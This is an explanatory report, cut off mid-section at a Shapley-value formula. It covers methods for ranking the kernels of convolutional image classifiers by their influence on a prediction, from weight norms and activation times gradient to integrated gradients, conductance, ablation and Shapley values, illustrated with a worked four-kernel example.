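# Finding the most influential kernels in a convolutional network and the image regions they respond to

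## What a kernel computes, and two questions to ask of it

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model most often used to classify images. It passes a picture through a series of layers, and each convolutional layer contains a set of kernels. A kernel is a small block of learned weights that responds to some local pattern wherever it occurs in the picture. In the early layers these patterns are textures and simple shapes. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) gives dog heads and bicycle wheels as examples for the later layers.

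Inception-v3, an image classifier that Ghorbani and Zou analysed in *Neuron Shapley* (2020), has 17,216 kernels before its final layer of class scores. Only a small subset of a network's kernels seems to be relevant to each decision. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues reached this conclusion in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) by measuring how much each kernel in parts of ResNet-50, a classifier from 2016, raised or lowered the winning class's score on 50,000 images. Explaining a prediction therefore requires finding those kernels, and then finding the part of the image behind each one's effect.

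### From weights to a feature map

A convolutional layer places the kernel over one patch of the input, multiplies each learned weight by the number beneath it, and adds up the products and a learned bias. It then applies a nonlinearity, usually a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. The result is the kernel's activation at that position. The layer repeats this with the same weights as the kernel slides across the input, and the activations form a grid called the feature map.

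*Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, uses a 3 × 3 input and a 2 × 2 kernel, which has four possible positions and so gives a 2 × 2 output. Suppose the input has the rows (1, 0, 2), (0, 3, 1) and (2, 1, 0), and the kernel has the rows (1, −1) and (0, 1), with a bias of −1. At the top left, the products are 1, 0, 0 and 3. They sum to 4, the bias reduces this to 3, and the ReLU leaves it unchanged. At the top right, the products sum to −1, the bias reduces this to −2, and the ReLU turns it into 0. The bottom-left position gives −3 before the ReLU and 0 after it, and the bottom-right position gives 1. The feature map is [3 0; 0 1], where the semicolon separates the top row from the bottom one. The kernel "detects a pattern" only in the sense that its weights give a large sum wherever the top-left and bottom-right inputs it covers are large and the top-right one is small.

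A colour image has three numbers per pixel (red, green and blue), so a kernel in the first layer needs depth as well as width and height. Le and Borji (2017), in *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons*, count the weights for a 5 × 5 kernel on a 32 × 32 colour image: 5 × 5 × 3 = 75, plus one bias. In later layers the depth is the number of feature maps that the previous layer produced, which can run to hundreds. In general, for kernel *k* at position (*x*, *y*),

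$$a_k(x,y)=\max\Big(0,\; b_k+\sum_{c}\sum_{i,j} w_k(i,j,c)\,v(sx+i,\;sy+j,\;c)\Big)$$

where *v* is the input, *c* runs over its channels, *i* and *j* run over the kernel's width and height, *b* is the bias, and *s* is the stride, the number of steps the kernel moves each time. Designers often add a border of *p* zeros around the input, called padding, so that the kernel can reach the edges. With an input *n* cells wide and a kernel *m* cells wide, Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, give the width of the feature map as (*n* + 2*p* − *m*)/*s* + 1, with the fraction rounded down. Le and Borji's kernel, at stride 1 and without padding, fits 28 positions each way. So 76 learned numbers produce 784 activations, and a pattern that moves across the image moves across the feature map with it.

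(Signal-processing textbooks would call this operation cross-correlation, because a true convolution flips the kernel first. As Dumoulin and Visin point out, the two become interchangeable once the weights are learned.)

In this report, a kernel is the whole three-dimensional block of weights that produces one feature map. Dumoulin and Visin use the word both for this block and for each flat slice of it, the part applied to a single input map. One of their diagrams has two input maps and three output maps, which makes six slices but only three kernels in the sense used here. Many papers use "filter" for the same object. Others use "channel" for its output, or "unit", which can also mean a single cell. The whole block is the natural thing to count because the layer sums the slices' results before passing them on, so no slice has an output of its own. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata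 and colleagues, 2021) likewise treats the input weights of one neuron as a single array of width by height by input channels.

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) pictures the stacked feature maps of one layer as a cube. Two of its axes are position in the image and the third is the channel. A slice at one position contains everything the layer computed there, while a slice at one channel contains a single kernel's response across the whole image. The channel slice is the one that matters for ranking kernels.

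A logit is the raw score the last layer gives to one class, before a final step converts the scores into probabilities. In an ordinary classifier, the class with the largest logit becomes the prediction. A gradient is the rate at which one number changes as another changes slightly. If raising an activation by 0.01 raises a logit by 0.02, the gradient of the logit with respect to that activation is 2. Ablation is a cruder method that replaces a kernel's entire feature map with a fixed value, such as zero or the map's mean, leaves the rest of the network alone, and measures how much the output changes.

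### Two questions

Judging a unit's function only by the inputs it responds to can be misleading. Lehky and Sejnowski (1988), in *Network model of shape-from-shading*, trained a network to work out the curvature of simple surfaces from their shading. Its hidden units developed receptive fields surprisingly like those of real neurons in the visual cortex that most researchers took to be edge or bar detectors. Nobody had linked such receptive fields with shading before, so an observer who knew only what made the units respond would have guessed the wrong function. Lehky and Sejnowski proposed also looking at a neuron's connections to later stages, which they called its projective field.

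The same two questions apply to a kernel: what in the image does it respond to, and how does its output affect the network's answer?

The receptive field, the set of input pixels that can influence one cell of the feature map, limits the answer to the first question. Its size depends on the layers below. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) showed that pixels inside the receptive field do not all influence the cell equally.

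The projective field belongs to the second question. Le and Borji use the term for the set of units that a given unit feeds. If the next layer has a 3 × 3 kernel at stride 1, for example, one cell feeds a 3 × 3 patch of each new feature map. Melander and colleagues use it for the unit's effect on the final output, which is the sense used here. A wiring diagram shows which later cells an activation can reach, but reaching them may hardly change the output.

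People often say figuratively that a kernel "attends to" an ear or a wheel, meaning that its activations are large there. This is unrelated to the attention layers of transformers, a different family of networks, which compute for each input how much every position should draw on every other. A convolution applies the same weights at every position, whatever the image shows.

Answering one question does not answer the other, because a pixel affects the output through a kernel only if the pixel changes the kernel's activation and that activation changes the output. A kernel's feature map shows where the kernel is active, but not whether that activity affects the output, or whether it raises or lowers it. Melander and colleagues make the point about sign with ResNet-50. After a ReLU, activations are never negative, but a kernel's contribution (the share of the output score that some stated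 rule credits to it) can be. A highly active kernel may therefore be lowering the winning class's score.

The location of a kernel's activations can also mislead. Edges and textures occur all over a photograph, so a kernel that responds to them activates on the background as readily as on the object. The interface that Olah and colleagues built handles this by showing, when a user hovers over a channel, both a heat map of where the channel is active and a separate legend of the classes it supports. The heat map answers only the first question, but a reader could easily mistake it for an answer to the second because the legend is beside it.

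The gap also shows when researchers choose example images to illustrate a kernel. They usually pick the images that activate it most. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) adds a second method, which picks the images where the kernel is most relevant to a chosen prediction. This second set depends on the class, so one kernel can have several such sets.

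### A network with four kernels

The difference is easy to compute by hand in a small example with four kernels in one layer. Each kernel has a 2 × 2 feature map, and each cell in the map depends on a separate quarter of the image, as happens when a 2 × 2 kernel moves in steps of two over a 4 × 4 image. The activations for one image are as follows.

| Kernel | Feature map | What the score takes from it | Amount |
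|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0 0; 6 6] | 0.1 × the sum of all four cells | 1.2 |
| 2 | [2 0; 0 5] | 2 × the top-left cell | 4 |
| 3 | [0 3; 0 0] | the larger of the top-right cells of maps 3 and 4 | 3, jointly with kernel 4 |
| 4 | [0 3; 0 0] | the same maximum | 3, jointly with kernel 3 |

The score, which stands in for one class's logit, is 1.2 + 4 + 3 = 8.2.

Kernel 1 is the most active, with activations that sum to 12, but it contributes the least to the score. Kernel 2 has a total activation of 7 and contributes more than three times as much. Kernel 2 is also where the answers to the two questions differ most clearly. Its strongest activation, 5, comes from the bottom-right quarter of the image, so a map of what drives kernel 2 would be brightest there. However, the score doesn't depend on that activation, so changing the bottom-right quarter can't affect the score through kernel 2. The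 kernel's whole effect on this score comes from the top-left quarter, where its activation is only 2.

Kernels 3 and 4 pose a different difficulty because they have identical feature maps and the score uses only the larger of their two values. Turning off either kernel leaves the score at 8.2, but turning off both lowers it to 5.2. The credit each kernel gets depends on the rule for dividing it, and methods for ranking kernels disagree in such cases.

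### Influence on which number?

The claim that kernel 2 matters a lot is incomplete, because the 8.2 is for one class on one image. Suppose the same toy network has a second class, whose logit is the bottom-right cell of map 2, which is 5. With the same feature maps as before, kernel 2 supplies all of this logit, now from the opposite corner of the image, and the other three kernels supply nothing.

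Ranking kernels by influence requires a target score, the number whose dependence on each kernel is being measured. It may be one class's logit on one image, the recall of one class (the share of that class's images that the network labels correctly), or accuracy over a whole test set. The same kernel can seem far more influential under one score than under another. Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet, a network design from 2012, to recognise 365 kinds of places, and found a kernel whose strongest responses fell on beds. When they set its weights and bias to zero, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Averaged over 365 equally common classes, those two losses lower overall accuracy by about a tenth of a point. Zeroing another kernel, which responded to waterfalls, lowered accuracy on the waterfall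 class by 50 points.

Zhou and colleagues ran the experiment to settle a dispute. Earlier in 2018, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues had asked in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* whether class-selective kernels, those far more active on one class than on the rest, are the important ones. Using the network's loss on the whole test set as the target score, they found that they are not. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, selectivity and importance were negatively correlated (−0.428). Zhou and colleagues also found a weak link between selectivity and a kernel's effect on overall accuracy, but they reported that selectivity was a good predictor of a kernel's largest accuracy drop on any single class.

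That may overstate the relation. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) later put the correlation between selectivity and the largest drop in accuracy on any one class at about −0.22. The negative sign means that removing more selective kernels did more damage, but the relation is weak. Some highly selective kernels were critical to a class, and many were unimportant. The choice of score still changes the result. Selectivity describes what activates a kernel, and even with the more favourable score it is a poor substitute for measuring what the kernel does. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) reports from earlier ablation work that the class that loses accuracy is not always the one the kernel was selective for, and that gains on other classes can cancel the loss, leaving overall accuracy unchanged.

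The score can measure something other than correctness. Ghorbani and Zou allow any number that can be computed from the network, including the gap in performance between groups of people. In a face-recognition model that made biased predictions against Black women, they found a few kernels responsible for the disparity. Silencing them reduced the gap without much loss of overall accuracy, so a ranking by accuracy alone could have missed them. Melander and colleagues mostly use the largest logit, but also offer the sum of the top few logits and the entropy of the output, which measures how uncertain the prediction is.

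Even on a single image, a kernel's measured influence can depend on whether we use a logit or accuracy. Silencing kernel 1 in the toy network lowers the first class's logit from 8.2 to 7.0, so the kernel's influence on that logit is 1.2. The second class's logit is still 5, so the prediction stays the same and the kernel has no influence on accuracy for this image.

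## Ranking kernels by weights, activations and gradients

Ablation is the direct way to measure a kernel's influence on a target score, but it is slow. VGG-16, an image classifier with 13 convolutional layers, has 4,224 kernels, so testing each one means running the whole set of images through the network 4,224 times. Researchers have looked for scores they can compute without removing any kernels. Most of these come from work on pruning, which deletes a trained network's least useful kernels to make it smaller and faster. Researchers who want to explain a network can use the same scores to find its most influential kernels.

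### The size of the weights

The cheapest score uses nothing but the kernel's own weights. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, define it as the mean of the squared weights:

$$W_k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{c,i,j} w_k(i,j,c)^2$$

where *n* is the number of weights in the kernel. It requires no images and no run of the network. The usual justification, which *Compressing CNN models for resource-constrained systems by channel and layer pruning* (2025) repeats, is that small weights produce weak activations and that a kernel with weak activations adds little to the output.

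Neither step is safe. The 2 × 2 kernel worked through earlier, with rows (1, −1) and (0, 1), a bias of −1 and the feature map [3 0; 0 1], has a score of 3/4 = 0.75. Multiplying its weights and bias by 10 changes the feature map to [30 0; 0 10] and the score to 75. If the next layer's weights on this feature map are also divided by 10, that layer's output and everything after it stay the same, so the kernel's influence hasn't changed even though its score is 100 times larger.

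Many networks apply batch normalization between the convolution and the ReLU, which makes the size of a kernel's weights an even less reliable measure of its influence. For each channel, batch normalization subtracts the mean over a batch of images, divides by the standard deviation, multiplies by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β. Multiplying the kernel by 10 multiplies both the mean and the standard deviation by 10, so the division cancels the change (apart from the effect of a tiny constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero), and the next layer doesn't have to compensate. The overall size of a kernel's weights therefore has essentially no effect on the size of its output.

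Some pruning methods rank kernels by γ instead. γ partly measures the channel's size after normalization, but a later layer can undo its effect. For example, doubling γ and β and halving the next layer's weights on that channel leaves the output unchanged.

### The size of the response

A response norm measures how strongly the kernel fires on actual images. The simplest version is the sum of the kernel's activations:

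$$R_k=\sum_{x,y} a_k(x,y)$$

Dividing the summed activations by the number of cells gives the mean activation. Other versions use the square root of the summed squares, the standard deviation, or the share of nonzero cells. All of these measures need one forward pass per image.

In the four-kernel network from the previous section, the summed responses are 12, 7, 3 and 3, so kernel 1 ranks first despite its small effect on the score. The response norm doesn't measure what later layers do with the activations. It also changes under rescaling, since multiplying a kernel's weights and bias by 10 multiplies its response by 10, even if the next layer cancels the change.

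### Activation times gradient

To bring in the later layers, multiply the activation in each cell by the gradient of the target score *S* with respect to that cell, and add up the products over the feature map:

$$T_k=\sum_{x,y} a_k(x,y)\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial a_k(x,y)}$$

The score *T* comes from a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by a straight line with the same slope. If *S* followed that line as the feature map shrank to zero, it would fall by exactly *T*, so *T* estimates the effect of ablating the map to zero. One forward pass supplies all the activations and one backward pass all the gradients, so scoring every kernel in the network on one image takes about as much compute as one training step.

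The product of activation and gradient also doesn't change under rescaling. If a kernel's activations grow tenfold and the next layer's weights shrink to match, the gradient falls to a tenth and the product stays the same.

In the toy network, kernel 1 has a gradient of 0.1 in every cell, which gives 0.1 × 12 = 1.2. Kernel 2 has a gradient of 2 in the top-left cell and 0 elsewhere, which gives 2 × 2 + 0 × 5 = 4. For kernels 3 and 4, the score takes the maximum of two values, *a* from kernel 3 and *b* from kernel 4. The two are equal here, and a maximum has no single slope at a tie. If the program computes the maximum as *a* + ReLU(*b* − *a*) and follows the usual convention that the slope of the ReLU at zero is zero, the gradient is 1 for *a* and 0 for *b*, so kernel 3 gets 3 and kernel 4 gets 0.

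| Kernel | Summed response | Activation times gradient | Fall in the score if this kernel alone is zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate is exact for kernels 1 and 2 because the score depends on them linearly. For kernels 3 and 4, the estimate depends on how the code expresses the maximum. Writing it as *b* + ReLU(*a* − *b*) would assign all the credit to kernel 4.

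Unlike the formula above, Molchanov and colleagues' 2016 version uses the training loss (the error that training minimises) as the target score, averages over positions instead of summing, and takes the absolute value for each image before averaging over images. Dropping the sign makes sense for pruning, where any large change is a reason to keep the kernel, but the sign is worth keeping when explaining a prediction because it separates kernels that raise a logit from those that lower it.

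An old objection to using the gradient of the loss is that training pushes its average towards zero. Optimal Brain Damage, a pruning method from 1990, ignored the first-order term for this reason and used the curvature instead. A survey, *Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (2020), finds the first-order choice odd for the same reason. Molchanov and colleagues reply that positive and negative values on different images cancel in the average but not in the average of absolute values. If the products are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, their average absolute value is σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ, so a kernel whose product varies widely from image to image still gets a high score. The objection has little force when the target is one class's logit on one image, since training does not drive that gradient to zero.

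### Saturation and integrated gradients

A more serious weakness is that the gradient describes only small changes. Take a single activation *h* and the score

$$y=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-h)$$

This score equals *h* until *h* reaches 1, then stays at 1. At *h* = 3 the score is saturated, meaning that small changes in *h* don't affect it. The gradient is therefore 0, and activation times gradient gives 3 × 0 = 0, even though setting *h* to zero would lower the score from 1 to 0.

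Activation times gradient can also overstate a unit's influence. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) illustrates this with a unit whose output *h* passes through ReLU(*h* − 1). The printed example puts *h* just below 1, where the slope is zero, but the example works if *h* is just above 1. At *h* = 1.1, the resulting score is 0.1, while activation times gradient gives 1.1 × 1 = 1.1, eleven times as much.

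Integrated gradients fixes both by averaging the slope along a path instead of taking it at the end. The method was designed for pixels: start from a baseline image, such as a black one, move in a straight line to the real image, and accumulate the gradient on the way. Applied to a hidden layer, it treats the layer's feature maps as the input. With *a* for all the activations in the layer and *a*′ for their baseline values, a kernel's contribution is

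$$I_k=\sum_{x,y}\big(a_k(x,y)-a'_k(x,y)\big)\int_0^1\frac{\partial S\big(a'+\alpha(a-a')\big)}{\partial a_k(x,y)}\,d\alpha$$

For the saturated score with a baseline of zero, the path runs from *h* = 0 to *h* = 3. The slope is 1 for the first third and 0 for the rest, so its average is 1/3 and the contribution is 3 × 1/3 = 1. For the ReLU(*h* − 1) example, the contribution is 0.1, which is also correct.

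Computers approximate the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps, each needing its own forward and backward pass through the layers above. Melander and colleagues use ten steps for their contributions in ResNet-50 because they found activation times gradient prone to noise when computed at a single point. Ten steps is fairly coarse for a score with a sharp corner. If the saturated example is sampled at the midpoints of ten equal steps, the slope is 1 at three of them, and the estimate is 0.9 instead of 1.

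The main advantage of integrated gradients is completeness, meaning that the contributions of all the kernels in a layer add up to the difference between the score at the real activations and the score at the baseline. This follows from the chain rule. At each point on the path, the gradients times the rates at which the activations are changing add up to the rate at which the score is changing, and integrating that rate gives the final score minus the starting score. Melander and colleagues describe the contributions as adding up to the output itself, which is true only when the baseline score is zero. Completeness applies to one layer at a time, so adding contributions from several layers would count the same score difference repeatedly.

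Completeness fixes the total of the kernels' scores, but not how that total is divided among them. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives the toy network's kernels 1.2, 4, 3 and 0, the same scores as activation times gradient, because kernels 3 and 4 stay tied along the whole path. Splitting the 3 evenly between those two kernels would also satisfy completeness.

Contributions are measured relative to a baseline, and the choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of path. If the saturated example starts from *h* = 2 instead of 0, the score is 1 at both ends and the contribution of *h* is 0. In the toy network, starting kernel 3's top-right cell at 1 and everything else at 0 keeps kernel 3 ahead of kernel 4 until the end, so the whole increase of 2 is attributed to kernel 3. Starting kernel 4's cell at 1 instead attributes the 2 to kernel 4. Zero activations are the natural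 baseline for comparison with ablation to zero, and the average feature map is the natural baseline for comparison with ablation to the mean. A black image is not equivalent to zero activations, since biases can leave many kernels active even when every pixel is zero.

### Conductance

Dhamdhere and colleagues carry integrated gradients from the pixels to the hidden units by another route. They leave the path in the image, running from a baseline image *x*′ to the real image *x*, and keep only the part of each pixel's effect that passes through a given unit. The conductance of a unit *y* is

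$$\mathrm{Cond}^{y}=\sum_i (x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

where *i* runs over the pixels and both gradients are taken at the image *x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′). A kernel's conductance is the sum over the cells of its feature map. Leaving out the sum over pixels gives the amount that flows from one pixel through the unit, so the same definition can produce a map of the image as well as a ranking.

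Conductance is also complete if everything that reaches the output passes through the chosen layer. In a network with skip connections, which carry a layer's input around it and add it back later, the layer after the addition meets this condition.

Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that total conductance can be computed with standard gradient operators. The definition involves a gradient for every pair of pixel and unit, so Dhamdhere and colleagues had added gradient operators to TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. They also limited one experiment to 100 images because the computation scaled badly. Most of this work is unnecessary because the sum over pixels of (*x* − *x*′) times ∂*y*/∂*x* is the rate at which the unit's activation changes as the image moves along its path. Total conductance is therefore integrated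 gradients on the hidden layer, along the path the activations trace as the black image turns into the photograph.

That path is usually curved, and the curve can change the ranking. Suppose the score is the smaller of *p* + *q* and 1, where *p* and *q* are the activations of two kernels and both equal 1 for the finished image. As the image brightens from black, *p* rises from 0 to 1 during the first half and *q* during the second. The score has already reached 1 when *q* starts to rise, so *p* has a conductance of 1 and *q* has a conductance of 0. A straight line in the hidden layer raises both together and gives each of them 0.5. Removing either kernel alone would leave the score at 1. These results are all arithmetically correct, but it's hard to see why the order in which two kernels switch on as an image brightens should decide which one mattered for the finished image.

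### How well the scores predict removal

In 2016, Molchanov and colleagues tested how well the faster scores match the effect of removing kernels. They used VGG-16, which they had trained further on nearly 6,000 photographs of 200 bird species. They removed each of its 4,224 feature maps in turn and ranked the maps by the absolute change in the loss. They then compared this ranking with the one from each faster score, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones.

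Within a layer, the Taylor score averaged 0.73, mean activation 0.56 and weight size 0.27. The Taylor score did best in the first layer (0.95) and worst in the eighth (0.54). Across all layers together it fell to 0.14, and it recovered to 0.73 only after each score was divided by the overall size of the scores in its layer. Averaging over positions probably did not help the comparison across layers, because the sum approximates the effect of removing a kernel, and an average shrinks a kernel's score more when its feature map has more cells.

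The advantage was much smaller on AlexNet trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Within layers, the Taylor score reached 0.58 and weight size 0.57. Across layers, without the correction, weight size reached 0.67 and the Taylor score only 0.11. Weight size can evidently work in some networks, even without a mathematical guarantee.

A later version, in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues, 2019), did far better. It attaches an imaginary gate, a multiplier fixed at 1, to each channel and scores the channel by the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the gate. That gradient equals activation times gradient at the gate's location, summed over the channel's positions. The paper compared scores with the measured effect of setting each filter to zero, using three networks trained on ImageNet and a few thousand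 images. The table gives the Spearman correlations across all the layers tested.

| Score | ResNet-101 | VGG11-BN | DenseNet-201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate after batch normalization | 0.965 | 0.999 | 0.932 |
| Taylor score of 2016, on layer outputs | 0.287 | 0.968 | 0.472 |
| Batch-normalization scale γ | 0.807 | 0.257 | 0.597 |
| Weight norm | 0.587 | 0.812 | 0.300 |

The correlation depends heavily on the gate's position. In ResNet-18, a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10, moving the gate from after a batch normalization to before it cut the correlation for one set of layers from 0.955 to 0.275. The rescaling argument suggests that this is because normalization cancels any small change in a channel's size when it uses the current batch's statistics. The gradient at a gate placed before normalization is therefore close to zero, even though normalization can't cancel the removal of the whole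 channel.

These correlations hold when one kernel at a time is removed from an otherwise intact network. When Molchanov and colleagues pruned ResNet-18 without further training, a ranking computed once at the start did clearly worse than one recomputed after each round of removals. Removing some kernels changes how much the rest matter, as with kernels 3 and 4 in the toy network.

The evidence on conductance comes from single predictions. Dhamdhere and colleagues took 100 ImageNet photographs and an Inception network with 5,484 filters in the layers studied. For each image and each score, they removed the ten highest-ranked filters one at a time and correlated the score with the drop in the winning class's logit. The correlation was 0.79 for conductance, 0.92 for activation times gradient, and 0.07 for activation alone. Each score was tested on its own top ten, so the figures do not compare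 the same filters. They regard the 0.92 as partly an artefact, because removing one filter at a time is much like taking a gradient. That objection is fair if the aim is to divide up the whole prediction, but the same similarity is a reason to use activation times gradient to estimate the effect of removing a single kernel with little compute.

Conductance did better on another task, selecting filters for classification. Dhamdhere and colleagues selected a few filters for each of four groups of five classes and trained a simple linear classifier on those filters alone. With five filters, the average accuracy was 69% using conductance, 57% using activation times gradient and 47% using activation. With twenty, the gap between conductance and activation times gradient was smaller, at 88% to 84%. They also found that removing an average of 3.7 high-conductance filters was enough to change the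 network's prediction for an image.

### What recent pruning work adds

Pruning papers from 2025 and 2026 do not agree on which score is best. *AgenticPruner* (2026), in its review of earlier work, says Taylor scores perform better across diverse architectures. *PruneNAS* (2026) notes that random channel removal has been competitive in some settings, and *Spectral Complex Autoencoder Pruning* (2026) cites an analysis in which different criteria produced nearly identical rankings. *Loss-Aware Automatic Selection of Structured Pruning Criteria for Deep Neural Network Acceleration* (2025) finds no widely accepted rule and uses an algorithm to choose the criterion.

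Much of the confusion probably comes from retraining. Researchers normally retrain a network after pruning it, which lets the surviving kernels adapt, and then compare the retrained networks. Feng, Tao and Wang (2024), in *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?*, trained 37,000 models to test whether the loss just after pruning predicts accuracy after retraining. In their main tests, they deleted many different random sets of filters, each containing half the filters in every layer, and recorded the training loss before retraining and the test accuracy after it. If the loss predicted the accuracy, their rank correlation should be clearly negative. It was 0.02 for ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, 0.01 for VGG-19 on CIFAR-100 and 0.19 for ResNet-18 on ImageNet. With VGG-19, 71% of the random choices led to higher accuracy after retraining than the choice with the lowest loss before it.

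This weakens the case for using gradient scores to choose what to prune, but mostly doesn't affect their use in explanation. An explanation concerns the network as it stands, before retraining lets some kernels compensate for the loss of others. Feng and colleagues accept that minimising the immediate damage can still be a sound criterion when no retraining follows. High accuracy after pruning and retraining is therefore weak evidence that the ranking found the kernels the original network relied on.

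The same caution applies to a recent use of activation times gradient outside image recognition. In *REACH*, Ngorima, Helberg and Davel (2026) studied a convolutional network that estimates how a radio signal changes on its way to or from a moving vehicle. The network's input is a grid of radio frequencies and times. They ranked the 256 filters in each of its five blocks by the absolute activation times the absolute gradient, averaged over positions and examples. Because they took absolute values before averaging, positive and negative effects don't cancel. A filter with effects of +3 in one cell and −3 in another has a net effect of 0 in the Taylor formula, but here it counts as highly relevant.

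Ngorima and colleagues labelled 232 of the 1,280 filters redundant because they ranked low under all six radio conditions tested. They then trained narrower networks from scratch, and a version with 210 filters per block had an average error only 0.16 decibels higher, well within the variation between training runs. This shows that a smaller network can perform about as well, but it doesn't test the ranking, because they never removed the 232 filters from the original network.

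## Ranking kernels by removing them

Ablation ranks kernels by how much the target score falls when each kernel's feature map is overwritten, one kernel at a time. Saturation can give an influential kernel a small gradient score, but ablation avoids this problem because it moves the activations all the way to the replacement value. The size of the drop depends on what replaces the feature map and on which other kernels are intact.

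### Choosing the replacement value

The simplest replacement is zero. Zhou and colleagues set the kernel's weights and bias to zero, which gives a zero feature map if a ReLU comes straight after the convolution. The map may not be zero if batch normalization comes in between, because a trained network normalizes with a stored mean and standard deviation. With a stored mean of 2, a standard deviation of 1, a scale of 1 and a shift of 3, an input of 0 becomes 0 − 2 + 3 = 1, so the next layer receives a 1 at every position. Setting the feature map to zero after the ReLU avoids this.

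After a ReLU, a kernel outputs zero when its pattern is absent, but zero may not be a neutral input for the later layers. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of language models, calls zero an arbitrary value for this reason. If a kernel's activation is close to 5 on nearly every image, it carries almost no information about the image, but the next layer's weights and biases were trained with that 5 present. Setting the activation to zero may therefore still lower the score a lot.

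Mean ablation replaces a kernel's feature map with its average map over a set of images, rather than with zeros. Suppose kernel 1 in the four-kernel network has an average map of [0 0; 5 5]. Its map for our image was [0 0; 6 6], and the score takes 0.1 of the sum, so zero ablation lowers the score by 0.1 × 12 = 1.2 and mean ablation lowers it by 0.1 × (12 − 10) = 0.2. The drop of 1.2 is everything the kernel adds to the score, but the drop of 0.2 is more useful for explaining why this image scored differently from others, because it measures only what the kernel adds beyond its usual amount.

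Resample ablation replaces the kernel's feature map with its map from another image, usually averaging the result over several such images. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that, like mean ablation, this deletes what varies across images and keeps what is constant. The kernel really does produce each replacement map, but the map may be inconsistent with those of the other kernels. For example, if a wheel kernel's map from a photograph of a car is inserted while the network processes a photograph of a dog, it indicates a wheel that no other kernel has detected.

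Ghorbani and Zou use the mean because it preserves the average signal entering the next layer. But Morcos and colleagues found that the mean did significantly more damage than zero when they removed growing numbers of feature maps from convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. This is probably because many kernels are rarely active. If a kernel's activation is 10 on one image in ten and 0 on the rest, its mean is 1, a value it never takes. Mean ablation therefore changes the network's computation on every image, while zero ablation changes it only on the one in ten where the kernel is active. For a kernel that is active on almost every image, the mean should do less damage than zero.

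### Redundant kernels

Zeroing the toy network's kernels one at a time lowers the score by 1.2, 4, 0 and 0. These drops add up to 5.2, although the score is 8.2. The remaining 3 comes from kernels 3 and 4, which each produce a value of 3. Only the maximum of the two values counts toward the score, so the 3 is lost only when both kernels are removed. A ranking by single ablation would therefore put both kernels at the bottom.

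Adding up the drops from single removals can also overstate the kernels' combined effect. If the score used the smaller of the two values instead of the larger, removing either kernel would lower the score by 3. The two drops would add up to 6, but removing both kernels would lower the score by only 3.

Testing pairs of kernels would catch both errors, but Inception-v3 has 17,216 kernels and therefore about 148 million pairs. It would also still miss a pattern that three kernels detect.

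Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026), in *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, looked for this problem in ResNet-18, VGG-16 and MobileNetV2, which they trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. They measured a channel's task relevance by correlating its average activation with the margin by which the correct class's logit beats the highest wrong one. To judge whether other channels in the same layer could replace it, they estimated how much of the variation in the layer's input the channel passes on, and how far its output overlaps with theirs. The overlap between two channels with correlation ρ is

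$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-\rho^2)$$

which is 0.14 for a correlation of 0.5, 0.83 for 0.9, and infinite for two identical channels such as kernels 3 and 4. A channel's overlap score is the average over all its peers in the layer.

Within layers of the trained networks, the rank correlation between the input variation a channel passes on and its task relevance averaged only 0.012. In untrained ResNet-18 and VGG-16 networks it was about 0.7, so the correlation nearly disappears during training. When Safaai and colleagues pruned the networks, measures of replaceability were more reliable than measures of task relevance at predicting which channels could be removed. Weight size was still the best single score on VGG-16.

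The overlap score is poor at finding pairs like kernels 3 and 4. In a layer of 512 channels, one near-duplicate with a correlation of 0.99 raises the average by only 0.004, about as much as a correlation of 0.09 with every other channel. A kernel with a single close substitute can therefore look almost unique. The measure of input variation grows with the size of the weights, so rescaling them can change it even when the network's output stays the same.

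### Shapley values

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, is a standard way in game theory to divide a joint result among the players who produced it. Each player's share is the amount the result rises when they join, averaged over every order in which the players could join one at a time.

In the toy network, the players are the four kernels, and a kernel that has not yet arrived has a zero feature map. The kernels can arrive in 24 orders. Kernel 1 always adds 1.2 and kernel 2 always adds 4, so those are their Shapley values. Kernel 3 adds 3 if it arrives before kernel 4 and nothing if it arrives after. It arrives before kernel 4 in 12 of the 24 orders, so its Shapley value is 1.5. Kernel 4 also has a value of 1.5, by the same reasoning. The four values add up to the full 8.2.

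Ghorbani and Zou write the value of kernel *i* as a sum over sets of kernels instead of orders:

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{V(S\cup\{i\})-V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

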